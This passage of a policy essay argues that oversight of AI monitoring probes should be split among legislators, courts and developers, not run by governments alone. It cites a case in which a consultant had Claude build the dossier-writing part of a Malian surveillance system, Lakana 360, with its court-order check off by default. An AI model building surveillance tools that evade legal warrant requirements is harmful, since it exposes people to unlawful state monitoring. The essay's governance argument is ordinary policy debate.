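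Developers would also find it hard to keep such a monopoly. Anyone can train a probe on an open-weight model, as McKenzie and colleagues did for about $7,000. A government that one company turns away can go to a competitor, and a court can order a company to hand over what it has. Developers aren't neutral either, since they sell to some governments and report on others.

It would be better to divide responsibility for the monitors than to have governments run them. Legislators would specify by law what a probe may look for, a court would decide when the state may learn who triggered it, and a developer would operate it under inspection. Legislators might still permit too much, but they would have to do so publicly.

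Legislation alone is not enough. Malian law requires a court order for some of the records that Lakana 360 uses, but the consultant had Claude build the part that writes dossiers and leave its warrant check off by default. He could do this because the people who wanted the dossiers also controlled the software. If a separate company had operated the system, somebody outside the intelligence service would at least have had to agree to this.
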